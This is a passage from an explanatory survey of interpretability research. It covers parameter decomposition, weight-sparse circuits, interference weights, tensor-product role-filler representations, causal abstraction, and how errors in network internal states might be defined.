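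The two methods gave different results on a network that used 50 neurons to compute 100 functions. Both split the matrix leading into the neurons into 100 components, one for each function. For the matrix leading out of them, the older method also found about 100 components, while the newer one found 50 that always acted as a single block. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey think the older method's result came from a poor choice of the number of active components. But they hadn't known beforehand which result to expect, so what counted as the true mechanisms was partly a matter of interpretation, even in a network built as a test case.

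### Decomposing a small language model

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) applied the approach to a whole language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They made two main changes. In addition to random masks, they used adversarial ones, which an optimiser chooses to damage the output as much as possible within the limits set by the importances. They also penalised components that many inputs need, because a single rank-one matrix can combine mechanisms that are never used together.

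The method allowed up to 38,912 components, but only 9,972 were live, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. On average, 205 were active at each token position. The model has fewer live components than neurons, of which there are 12,288, even though the components also cover attention. In the second layer, 386 of the 848 live components belong to attention, which leaves 462 for an MLP with 3,072 neurons. Linsefors used counts like these as evidence against superposition in neurons.

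The number of live components also stayed nearly constant when the researchers varied how much room the method had for them. Counted slightly differently, there were between 6,500 and 7,000 live components whether the method had half the original room or four times as much. In contrast, the number of live transcoder latents grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dictionary. This is some of the best evidence so far for an inventory of fixed size, although the components themselves could still differ each time.

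How well the components reproduce the model depends on which of them are active. The last column of the table gives the fraction of its original training the model had completed when its loss matched that of the active components.

| Components in use | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
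| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Running only the components with an importance above zero raises the loss by 0.23, so the correct token gets about 20 percent less probability on average. The supposedly unnecessary components therefore contribute something. A harsher, adversarial test searches for a damaging mask. The divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40 after 320, by which point the output had little to do with the original. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict, because an adversary can add up tiny interference effects from many unused components, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

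The components gave a lower loss than transcoders trained in the usual way with the same number of active parts. This advantage disappeared when the researchers trained both on the same objectives, though the components performed better on tests that differed from their training. In ratings by a language model, the inputs that activate a component were about as coherent as those that activate a transcoder latent when the researchers ignored importances below 0.1.

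The clearest gain was in attention, which earlier methods had struggled to split. Many language models have a head that mostly attends to the previous token, and researchers often treat that head as the unit. Here, one query component and one key component produced this behaviour across several heads. Removing the query component sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended strongly to them. Another query component handled verbs such as "is" and "seems", and mattered mainly when "it" or "there" came before the verb.

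The researchers also edited the model by hand, changing the output direction of one component that was active at the start of emoticons so that the model completed them as surprised faces. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples had the same effect with fewer side effects, and the researchers had picked a case favourable to manual editing. The edit is still useful as a test, because the component's description correctly predicted what changing it would do.

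### Training a network to be separable

Researchers can train a network whose parts are easier to separate, instead of taking an ordinary one apart. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) forced most weights to zero by keeping only the largest entries in each weight matrix after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections and the model was less able to spread a concept over many neurons.

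The models learned to predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well. The nodes of a circuit were single neurons, attention channels, and points where a layer reads from or writes to one number of the residual stream. Its edges were the nonzero weights between them. The search fixed every node outside the circuit at its average activation. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model equally good at predicting code.

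The circuit that closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark has 12 nodes and nine edges. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal, which the model uses to close the string with the matching mark. The circuit's four main components have only 41 connections to the whole network, so someone might find the circuit without knowing the task in advance.

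Models with sparse weights need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the best models. For a fixed model size, making the weights sparser also makes predictions worse. Circuits for harder tasks still contained nodes with several roles. In a comment on Leo Gao's announcement of the work (2025), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to something like the principles a model uses to make important decisions, which presumably involve far more than a handful of nodes.

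One possible way around the inefficiency of sparse models is to train one alongside an existing dense model, with maps that translate activations between the two. Gao and colleagues changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second, similar experiment had a weaker effect. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) directly factorises a dense model's weight matrices into sparse ones, whose parts serve as units for circuits.

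Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether single weights have a clear role outside any chosen task. They removed one weight at a time, recorded which predictions changed, and had a language model write a short program to identify the places where the weight matters. The program passed if restoring the weight only in those places undid at least three quarters of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid at most a quarter. It also had to work reliably on new text.

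| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia 70M (dense) | 0.4% |

Sparse training makes individual weights easier to describe, and this result doesn't depend on the method used to find circuits. But at least 85 percent of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no reliable short description.

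### Connections that serve no purpose

Even with a perfect list of features, the connections between them could be hard to read. In the earlier example of three features in a plane, the network only has to copy each feature to the output. The combined weight WᵀW has a 1 between each feature and its own output, but also −0.5 between each feature and the other two outputs. Those extra connections exist only because three directions have to share two dimensions. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call them interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*.

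*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) discusses two definitions of an interference weight. It could be the difference between a weight and the value that weight would have if the network had room for every feature. Or it could be any weight that doesn't help the network, so that removing it leaves the loss unchanged or lowers it. The second definition is easier to test, and the paper uses it to study a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. Turner, Wu and Batson trained a transcoder for the MLP layer and calculated the direct connections between tokens, positions, transcoder latents and outputs. This gave them about 331 million "virtual weights", more than 100 times the number of parameters in the model.

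In one example, the model has to predict "E" after "IN" in "ACETYLCHOLINE". The largest direct connection from "IN" goes to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training text. Someone who used the largest weights to infer what the model has learned would be badly misled.

The researchers scored each weight in two ways. Effectiveness estimates how much the weight changes the model's output probabilities, whether for better or worse. Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the weight is removed, so a harmful weight has a negative score. If a weight adds an amount a to the score of a single token whose probability is p, its effectiveness on that input is

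½ a² p(1 − p)

Adding 2 to the score of a token with probability 0.2 gives 0.32. Adding 4 to the score of a token with probability 0.0001 gives only 0.0008, because other paths have already made that token very unlikely. This is roughly what happens to "utions", whose connection was harmful and about a thousand times less effective than the most effective ones from "IN".

Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size, so size alone didn't separate them. Effectiveness separated them better. Removing the least effective 70 percent of the weights raised the loss by only 0.01, and the most effective weights were almost all helpful. But in the middle of the range, helpful and harmful weights were mixed.

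More discouragingly, many useful weights remained. In a random sample, 48 percent were helpful on average, though for many of these the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Even by a strict count, there are tens of millions of helpful connections in a model with fewer than three million parameters. Turner and colleagues conclude that removing interference isn't enough and that researchers need better units, such as ones that group tokens by language or part of speech. They expect components found by parameter decomposition to have interference weights between them too, because they interact through the same crowded residual stream.

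### Is a component better defined than a feature?

Components have a clear advantage over features because a component is by definition something the network uses, which has to be shown separately for a feature. Describing a network with components also doesn't require assuming that each concept has only one dimension. For example, rotating a colour wheel by 30 degrees takes two rank-one matrices that always act together, however many hues there are.

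Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey tested a similar case by inserting an identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, into the middle of their five-feature model. Their method had 20 components available but used only two for this matrix, the fewest that can add up to it. A transcoder could have split the same step into more and more latents.

Five features pass through that matrix, but the network does the same thing to all of them, so in that sense there is only one mechanism and should be only one component. Components therefore describe what a network does differently on different inputs, and they can miss distinctions that it represents but doesn't act on at that step. A researcher who wants to know what an activation represents would still need features.

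The definition also leaves several choices open. The weight on the importance loss affects how finely the method splits a network. When Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey set it too low, several components shared one function, and when they set it too high, the single block in the 50-neuron network broke into about 100 pieces. No general measure of simplicity exists either. Some components in the language model, including one that is active on both words about women and scientific text, appear to combine unrelated mechanisms. Larger mechanisms require a further step that groups rank-one components, and Bushnaq and colleagues didn't tune that step carefully.

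Olah and colleagues question the assumption that mechanisms add up. Suppose a network stores two features as +1 and −1 on the same axis and has to double both. A single weight of 2 is enough, while two separate mechanisms with a weight of 2 each would add up to 4, so they must share one weight. A decomposition can treat that weight as one component. But if two mechanisms only partly share their weights, the resulting weight may be closer to the larger of the two values than to their sum, in which case no sum of components would separate the mechanisms correctly.

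### What counts as a circuit

A circuit is supposed to be the part of a network that produces a particular behaviour, but its size depends heavily on how researchers treat the rest of the network. Given "The princess lost", Goodfire's small model assigns a probability of 0.59 to "her". Bushnaq and colleagues found six components that raise this to 0.90 when all the others are switched off. Four of them carry the information that a princess is female, and the other two respond to "lost" by predicting a pronoun. But when an adversary could choose which of the other components to switch back on, the probability fell below 0.0005.

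A circuit with 150 components holds up better against the adversary. It includes parts of the computation that the small circuit leaves out, such as components that suppress other continuations. The small circuit's higher score is a reason to doubt it, since an accurate description of the model should also reproduce the model's uncertainty.

Drori (2026) found the same problem in weight-sparse models, in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. Drori confirmed that their circuits are usually smaller than those of dense models, then ran the circuit search on a nonsense task, in which the next word had to be "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 percent of the time, although the model had no reason to have learned this task. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about ten nodes.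 In other circuits, some nodes had a different meaning once the rest of the network was removed.

In another test, Drori searched for circuits using sentences with one male and one female name, where the model had to choose the pronoun for the first person. When both names had the same gender, the full model was right 81 percent of the time but many of the circuits were almost always wrong, so they used a shortcut that the full model didn't rely on. Drori set removed nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues had set them to their averages. Using zero gave smaller circuits but may have made the problem worse. The criticism applies to the search method, not to sparse training.

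In a reply to Drori, one of the developers of parameter decomposition explains that a search can remove important nodes whose effects cancel. The developer suspects that some recent work on neurons has the same flaw. The verb circuits of Arora and colleagues are probably less vulnerable to it, because they ranked neurons by estimated influence instead of searching for the set with the best score.

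A circuit is therefore well defined only relative to a task, an acceptable error and a rule for treating the rest of the network. Six components may be enough to produce an answer, while even 150 may not include every component that could change it.

Testing an explanation's predictions on new inputs doesn't depend on any of these choices. Gao and colleagues found a circuit that determines whether the model closes one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. The average encodes the list's nesting depth, so its strength matters as well as its presence. If this account is right, a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The complete sparse model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

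## Whether parts are combined by rules that can be read back

"Ann loves Bo" and "Bo loves Ann" contain the same words, so adding up one vector per word gives both sentences the same activation. A network could represent them differently by having a separate unit for every word in every position, such as "Ann as the one who loves", or by using a rule to combine representations of words with representations of positions. A researcher could read off who loves whom in either case, but only the rule would extend to a word in a position where it has never appeared.

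### The argument from systematicity

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn used pairs of sentences such as "Ann loves Bo" and "Bo loves Ann" to argue that neural networks could not, by themselves, explain human thought. Anyone who can think one of these thoughts can also think the other, a property they called systematicity. They explained this by proposing that both thoughts contain the same constituents and that mental processes respond to how those constituents fit together. Logical inference also depends on arrangement. We can conclude "Ann sings" from "Ann sings and Bo dances", and the same step is valid for any two statements joined by "and" because it depends only on how they are arranged.

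A network with one node for each complete thought has no such constituents. It could have a node for "Ann loves Bo" and none for "Bo loves Ann", and if training produced both, that would be a coincidence. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that a network without constituents that have causal roles fails to explain systematicity, and that a network with them is just one way of building a symbol system.

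Paul Smolensky, another cognitive scientist, answered that a vector can carry structure even though its parts don't sit side by side like words on a page. He presented his construction, the tensor product representation, in 1987 and published it in full in 1990. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected that the parts of such a vector aren't really there, so they can't cause anything. Researchers can now check this in a trained network by changing one supposed part of an activation and seeing whether the network behaves as if that part of the input had changed.

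### Composition and superposition

Both sides said networks have distributed representations, but the term covers two different strategies. Olah (2023) separates them in *Distributed Representations*, using examples from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. Suppose there are four colours and four shapes, and each neuron is either on or off.

| Code | Neurons | A red circle | A red circle and a blue square together |
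|---|---|---|---|
| Local: one neuron for each coloured shape | 16 | One neuron is on | The code keeps them apart |
| Compositional: one neuron for each colour and each shape | 8 | Two neurons are on | The code loses which colour goes with which shape |
| Dense: a different on-off pattern for each coloured shape | 4 | Up to four neurons are on | The two patterns run together |

The compositional code already has a pattern for a green triangle, even if the network has never encountered one. The dense code lacks this advantage because its patterns are arbitrary, but it can represent the most items. Olah calls the dense code superposition and argues that the two strategies compete. With m on-off neurons, a network can store m features that combine freely or about 2ᵐ items that never occur together. Networks can mix both strategies when features are sparse.

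Only the local code can represent two objects at once, but it needs a neuron for every combination. A linear probe for "red" would also succeed on this code by adding up the four neurons for red shapes, even though the code has no unit for red.

### Binding two names to two roles

Smolensky's construction is economical, like the compositional code, but it also records which part has which role. It describes a structure as a set of fillers, such as names, each in a role, such as lover. Let Ann be a = (1, 0) and Bo be b = (0, 1), and let the lover's role be r₁ = (1, 0) and the loved one's role be r₂ = (0, 1). We can leave out the verb because it is the same in both sentences.

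To bind a name to a role, multiply every number in the name's vector by every number in the role's vector. This gives a grid of four numbers. Adding the grids for both names gives

M = a r₁ᵀ + b r₂ᵀ

For "Ann loves Bo", M has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). For "Bo loves Ann", the rows are (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the sum now distinguishes the sentences. To find out who does the loving, multiply M by the lover's role:

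M r₁ = a(r₁·r₁) + b(r₂·r₁)

The first dot product is 1 and the second is 0, so the result is a, which stands for Ann. The same multiplication gives Bo for the other sentence.

Now suppose the roles overlap, with r₂ = (0.6, 0.8). The grid for "Ann loves Bo" has the rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and multiplying by r₁ gives (1, 0.6), or Ann plus 0.6 times Bo. Ann is still the closest name, but a little noise could change that. Multiplying instead by u = (1, −0.75) recovers Ann exactly, because u has a dot product of 1 with r₁ and 0 with r₂. However, u is longer than r₁, so it magnifies any random noise in the grid.

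| Overlap of the two roles | Multiplying by the lover's role gives | Noise magnified by the exact method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ann | 1 times |
| 0.6 | Ann + 0.6 Bo | 1.25 times |
| 0.95 | Ann + 0.95 Bo | 3.2 times |
| 1 | Ann + Bo | No exact method exists |

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) explains that exact recovery is possible whenever the roles are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Only two roles can be linearly independent in two dimensions. If we gave the verb a third role and spaced the three at 120 degrees, multiplying by the lover's role would give Ann minus half of "loves" and minus half of Bo. We would then have to pick the closest known word, which can still work well in practice.

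Recovering a filler is a linear operation, so a linear probe for the subject of a sentence should succeed if a network binds words in this way. The probe should also succeed if the network has a separate direction for every word in every role, because the network adds those directions together too. A sparse autoencoder could learn a latent for "Ann as lover" in either case. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have to test whether the vector for a word in a role follows from the vectors for the word and the role.

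### Fitting roles and fillers to a trained network

In 2019 Thomas McCoy and others introduced a way to look for this structure in recurrent networks not designed to have it. The researcher chooses a set of roles and trains a small model to reproduce the network's activations. The small model has one vector for each filler and each role. It binds fillers to roles as above, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a linear map. The researcher then replaces the network's activations with the small model's output and checks whether the rest of the network still gives the right answer.

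McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrate the method with ten recurrent networks that reverse lists of letters. When each letter's role was its position counted from both ends, the imitation gave the correct reversed list at least 99.98 percent of the time in every network. Counting from the end alone worked nearly as well, but counting from the start alone did badly, although both schemes gave the model the same number of parameters. Giving every letter the same role, which ignores order, also failed on these networks but worked on networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, a task for which the original order doesn't matter. The fit therefore reflects what a network has learned to keep. A more flexible model doesn't automatically fit better, since a scheme with 729 roles did worse than the both-ends scheme, which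 had 21.

For language models, McCoy and colleagues first studied the activation on the full stop after a sentence. They trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the sentence from that activation alone, then replaced the activation with the imitation. In all seven models they tested, the decoder still reconstructed simple subject-verb-object sentences perfectly. For more complex sentences, roles based on word order fitted much better than roles based on grammar, so the activation seems to store a list of words more than a syntax tree.

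At the middle layer of GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, the reader reconstructed 96 percent of the complex sentences from the imitation but only 71 percent from the real activation. McCoy and colleagues infer that the model has a noisy version of the structure, which the imitation cleans up. That is plausible, but the imitation is built from the correct words and roles, so it can also restore information that the model has partly lost. Success in this test therefore shows that the structure is sufficient to produce the right output, but not that the model's own activation has all of it.

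The experiments with GPT-OSS itself are stronger evidence because they don't depend on a separate reader. The model did arithmetic, solved syllogisms, predicted the output of Python code and rewrote English sentences in three ways. McCoy and colleagues replaced the input's activations at every layer with imitations, except those for fixed wording. Accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the original on all six tasks. This accuracy required roles specific to each task, and each token's imitation had to include information about earlier tokens as well as the token itself.

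They then changed single parts, which bears on Fodor and McLaughlin's objection. To turn "The economists stopped the polite tourists" into a sentence about polite economists, they subtracted the vector for "polite" as an adjective of the object and added the vector for "polite" as an adjective of the subject. When the model then rewrote the sentence in the present tense, it put "polite" in the new place 98 percent of the time. The average success rate over 31 kinds of edit was 90 percent. When they edited only the word's own token, replacing a word usually worked almost as well, but moving a word to another role worked much less well. The model therefore seems to spread information about structure over several tokens.

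These edits would also work if the model had memorised a direction for each word in each role. To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues left some pairs out when training the imitation, for example the letter C in third place, and tested it on inputs that contained them. If the network had an unrelated vector for each pair, the imitation could only guess where the new pairs belong, and with three new pairs it would be right one time in six. The imitations did much better than chance for nearly all the networks, including the language models' full stops and GPT-OSS on every task except arithmetic. This is the best evidence so far that a rule connects the pairs.

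Networks may still handle new combinations poorly. McCoy and colleagues cite an experiment in which networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. The imitation wasn't trained on the held-out pairs, but the network was, and it may have learned a regular vector for each pair only because its training included examples of that pair.

The fit also leaves some of the activation unexplained. For sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", Zhang and McCoy's imitations explained more than 90 percent of the variance in models that turn text into a vector, but only somewhat more than 60 percent in language models. The rest may be noise or content that the three roles don't cover.

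### Squares and colours on a game board

A factored description can easily look better supported than it is, as an example from the board game Othello shows. A network trained only on lists of moves keeps track of the board, and ordinary probes can read each of the 64 squares as empty, the current player's or the opponent's, using 192 directions. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) replaced these directions with one vector for each square, one for each of the three states, and a shared rule for binding them. Like the ordinary probes, the factored probe was about 99 percent accurate. When they used it to change a square's state in the network's representation, the network predicted the legal moves for the changed board almost without error.

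When Lee and colleagues gave each square a vector with 64 numbers, the directions they derived from the factored probe matched those from ordinary probes almost perfectly. This match was expected, because a factored probe of that size can reproduce any set of ordinary probes. A version with 52 numbers per square was just as accurate, which is better evidence of shared structure, though the reduction is modest. The vectors for the squares also lay on a curved surface that reflected the board's rows and columns, although the researchers had never given the probe the squares' positions.

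### Tags that link entities to attributes

A transformer has an alternative to packing a whole sentence into one vector, because it has a separate activation for each token. Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt identified a mechanism of this kind in language models in work published in 2024. As Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, describe it, the model adds the same abstract tag to an entity and to its attribute. Given "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", the relevant activations would be

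Alice + p, friendly + p, Bob + q, tall + q

where p and q are the tags. To complete the text, the model looks up the tag on Bob and retrieves the attribute with the same tag, "tall". Simple addition is enough here because the four sums stay at different positions. If the model exchanged the tags on "friendly" and "tall", it should answer "friendly" for Bob.

Li and Webb trained small transformers on this task and tested them by swapping tags. With varied training data, the answer always changed as predicted. That rate fell to 44 percent when each word had always been an entity or always been an attribute during training, and to 23 percent with a vocabulary of five words.

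### Variables for "first" and "second"

Some tasks require an even more abstract variable. In the prompt "dog tree dog, sun key sun, lamp fish", the third word repeats the first (the ABA rule), so the answer is "lamp". If the examples were "tree dog dog" and "key sun sun", the third word would repeat the second (the ABB rule), and the answer would be "fish". In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3 70B with random words, so that associations between particular words couldn't help. The model was right 95 percent of the time.

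The third word of the first example is "dog" under both rules, but it stands for A in one case and B in the other. Yang and colleagues copied the output of attention heads at this position from an ABB prompt into an ABA prompt. If a head passed on only the word "dog", nothing should happen. If it passed on the variable, the answer should move from "lamp" to "fish". With this and related swaps, they found three groups of heads:

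- Heads in early layers mark the last word of each example as A or B, according to which earlier word it repeats.
- Heads in middle layers use the examples to predict whether A or B comes next.
- Heads in later layers find the word that has this variable in the unfinished example.

Removing the most important heads in any group quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. The researchers had to remove almost all of the unimportant heads in the same layers to get the same effect. The middle heads were mostly different from ordinary induction heads, which continue a sequence by looking for an earlier copy of the same token. But the variables weren't perfectly abstract, because the outputs of the early and middle heads still contained some information about the particular words. The researchers also measured the effects of the swaps on only 20 prompts.

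Li and Webb asked when such variables develop. They trained small transformers on the same two rules. Then, from the activation at the last word of the example, they subtracted the average ABA activation and added the average ABB activation, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model switched to the other rule's answer.

| Change in the training data | Answers that switched |
|---|---|
| From 200 to 100,000 distinct examples | From almost none to 100% |
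| From 100 to 500 words | From 5% to nearly 100% |
| From two to ten rules, with 100 words | From 5% to 95% |
| From no words tied to one role to all words tied to one role | From 98% to almost none |

The last row matters most for interpretability because it shows that good performance on a task that looks symbolic is poor evidence of a symbolic mechanism. When every word always played the same role, the model answered familiar kinds of prompt almost perfectly without using the abstract variable. Models with small vocabularies eventually developed the variable if training continued long after they had learned to answer correctly.

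A plain MLP, without attention, also switched every time in all five runs. This suggests that varied data matter more than the transformer's design, though Li and Webb don't know how the MLP implements the variable. Their transformers used a different method from Llama for the final steps, rotating the representations of the two candidate words so that the right one was in the position from which the model reads its answer. So two networks can share a variable but differ in the rest of the algorithm.

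### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a general framework for swaps like these. A researcher proposes an algorithm with named variables and a map from the network's activations to those variables. The researcher then performs an interchange intervention, which replaces only the part of the activation that corresponds to one variable with its value from another input. The researcher makes the same swap in the algorithm and measures how often the two outputs agree.

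Suppose a network receives two pairs of items and must output yes if both pairs contain equal items or neither does, and no otherwise. The proposed algorithm stores whether the items in each pair are equal. For the input (3, 3, 5, 5), both results are true, so the answer is yes. If we replace the first result with the one from (3, 4, 5, 5), which is false, the algorithm's answer changes to no. If the network also stores this result, making the same replacement in the network should change its answer to no.

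The weak point is the map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be any reversible function, any algorithm that solves a task matches any network that solves it. This holds under fairly mild conditions, mainly that different inputs always produce different activations and that each layer has, for every possible output, some activation that produces it. Roughly, an unrestricted map can identify the input from its activation and assign the algorithm's variables their values for that input. After a swap, it can select an activation that makes the network give the required answer, so the map performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

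This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm they tested had one variable, the order of the names. With a flexible non-linear map, the algorithm matched Pythia language models perfectly even when the models' weights were still random and they couldn't do the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, the most flexible map scored close to 100 percent throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. A linear map came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model.

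Requiring a linear map, such as a rotation of the activation space, makes the test more informative because a rotation can't compare names or look up answers. If swapping a few rotated coordinates has the predicted effect, the network has probably already done most of the comparison or lookup. But this restriction assumes that the network encodes its variables linearly. A linear test would miss the variable in the small recurrent networks that store a token's place in a list by its order of magnitude, so failing the test doesn't show that a variable is absent. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that they had learned part of the task.

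Testing the map on new inputs is a separate check. Sutter and colleagues found that a non-linear map did badly on names that weren't in its training data, as a lookup table would. A convincing match should therefore use a kind of map chosen in advance, work on words and combinations that the map wasn't trained on, and clearly outperform the same procedure on an untrained network.

By these standards, the evidence for variables in language models holds up fairly well. Yang and colleagues copied activations directly, and Li and Webb added average differences, so neither experiment involved a trained map that could have done the task. The role-and-filler models do have a trained map, but it is linear and worked on held-out pairs. The researchers had more freedom in choosing the roles, since McCoy and colleagues wrote a parsing procedure for each of GPT-OSS's tasks. A scheme with more detailed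 roles than the network uses can still fit perfectly, so a good fit shows that some role-and-filler description works but not which one the network uses. In 2020 Paul Soulos and others trained a version that found its own roles in a small recurrent network. Finding roles for ordinary text in a large model would be a much harder test, because nobody could supply the parse in advance.

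## What counts as an error in an internal state

Engineers design codes so that damage can be detected, which gives errors in a code an exact definition. It is much less clear what makes an activation in a trained network wrong, because nobody decides in advance which activations the network may have.

### Codes and the gaps between valid states

Hamming (1950), in *Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes*, describes two early computers that together had 8,900 relays, two or three of which failed each day. The machines could detect a failure, but they often stopped computing when they did. Hamming wanted machines to correct the resulting errors as well.

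The repetition code, for example, sends 0 as 000 and 1 as 111, so only two of the eight possible triples are valid. If 010 arrives, the receiver knows there was an error without knowing which message the sender chose.

Hamming defined the distance between two strings as the number of positions in which they differ. If any two valid strings are at least D apart, a receiver can detect up to D − 1 flipped digits, because so few flips can't turn one valid string into another. Alternatively, it can correct any number of flips below D/2 by replacing the received string with the nearest valid one. If the valid strings are 000 and 111, D is 3, so the receiver can detect two flips or correct one, but it can't do both at once. If two flips turn 000 into 011, a receiver that only detects errors will flag 011 as invalid, but one that corrects errors will change it to 111.

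Longer codes waste less space. Hamming's seven-digit code has 16 valid strings among 128, each at least three flips from the others. Three of the digits are parity checks, set so that certain groups of digits contain an even number of 1s. If 0111100 arrives as 0111000, the first and third checks fail. Writing the results from the third check to the first, with 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, gives 101, which is binary for 5, the position of the flipped digit.

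A real number on its own has no such protection. If a network records a red as 0.40 saturated and noise changes this to 0.37, the result is still a valid state, but for a slightly paler red.

The four-number activation for coloured shapes is an intermediate case. If every input has exactly one colour and one shape, only four of the 16 on-off patterns are valid, and any two of them differ in at least two positions. The state (1, 1, 1, 0), which represents both red and blue, must then be wrong, though nothing in it shows which colour is correct. But if some inputs are partly red and partly blue, the same state may be accurate.

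Valid states can also form a curve. If hues are points on a circle of radius 1, an error that moves a point towards the centre is detectable, but one that moves it along the circle is not, because it produces another valid hue. Even a point off the curve may be meaningful. Gupta and colleagues found that activations moved towards the centre of the weekday ring when a sentence left the day uncertain. Someone who assumed that only points on the ring were valid would have mistaken this uncertainty for an error.

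### What rounding achieves

Suppose a value of 0 passes through 100 steps, and each step adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. If every step rounds its result to 0 or 1, the value changes only when the noise in a single step exceeds 0.5, which is five standard deviations. This turns a 0 into a 1 about three times in ten million steps, and a 1 into a 0 equally often. Over 100 steps, the chance of any error is about three in 100,000.

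Without rounding, the standard deviation of the total error grows with the square root of the number of steps and reaches 0.1 × √100 = 1.0 after 100 steps. Rounding once at the end then gives the wrong answer 31 percent of the time, because rounding works only while the error is small.

Removing noise by rounding also requires the features to have discrete strengths, not just a discrete set of features. If a feature's correct strength is 0.40, rounding it to 0 causes an error as large as the noise that typically builds up over 16 steps. A network that uses the exact strengths of its features therefore can't protect them by rounding. A ReLU removes some of the interference on inactive features, but it passes on the noise in active features unchanged.

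### Invalid states, false states and bad outputs

People use "error" for at least three things in a network. A state can be invalid, meaning it lies outside the set of valid states, it can be false, meaning it misrepresents the input or the world, or it can lead to a bad output. The table shows how one kind of error can occur without the others in a network that receives a blue circle. The valid strengths are 0 and 1, and later layers treat anything above 0.5 as 1.

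| Activation | Question | Answer | Invalid? | False? | Bad output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.8, 1, 0) | Colour | Blue | Yes | No | No |
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | Colour | Red | No | Yes | Yes |
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | Shape | Circle | No | Yes | No |
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | Colour | Red, through a fault in a later layer | No | No | Yes |

To recognise an invalid state, a researcher needs to know which states are valid but doesn't need to see the input. In principle, this doesn't require parsing the state into units, just as a parity check doesn't require decoding the message. But a large network has far too many valid states to list, so the researcher needs rules that describe them compactly, as parity rules do for Hamming's code. An inventory of units, with known rules for combining them, would be one way to get such a description.

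A researcher needs to know what a state represents and what is true to recognise that the state is false. The content doesn't have to come from a discrete unit. If the correct hue is at 90 degrees on the colour wheel, a state that represents the hue at 30 degrees is false, even though the wheel is continuous.

Recognising a bad output requires only a way to score outputs. However, the score doesn't show where the fault is, and it misses false internal states that happen not to affect the answer.

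### The problem of fixing content

False states are the hardest of the three to define, because calling a state false requires a reason for assigning it one content rather than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) introduces the problem with the crudest theory, on which a state represents whatever causes it. Suppose Joan sees a small fox and believes it is a cat. Since a small fox caused this belief, the theory gives it the content "a cat or a small fox", which makes it true. The same reasoning applies to every apparent mistake, so the theory makes error impossible.

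Interpretability researchers face the same problem with the neuron that responds to cat faces and car fronts. Its responses to cars are errors if it is a cat detector, but correct if Cammarata is right that it detects a V shape. A list of the images that activate the neuron doesn't show which description is right.

The philosopher Fred Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. Some ocean bacteria carry tiny magnets that guide them down into oxygen-free mud, and a person with a bar magnet can kill them by leading them upwards. The magnets are in error if their function is to indicate oxygen-free mud, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, which they still do. Dretske saw that evolution doesn't clearly favour either description, since the magnets indicate the mud by indicating the field.

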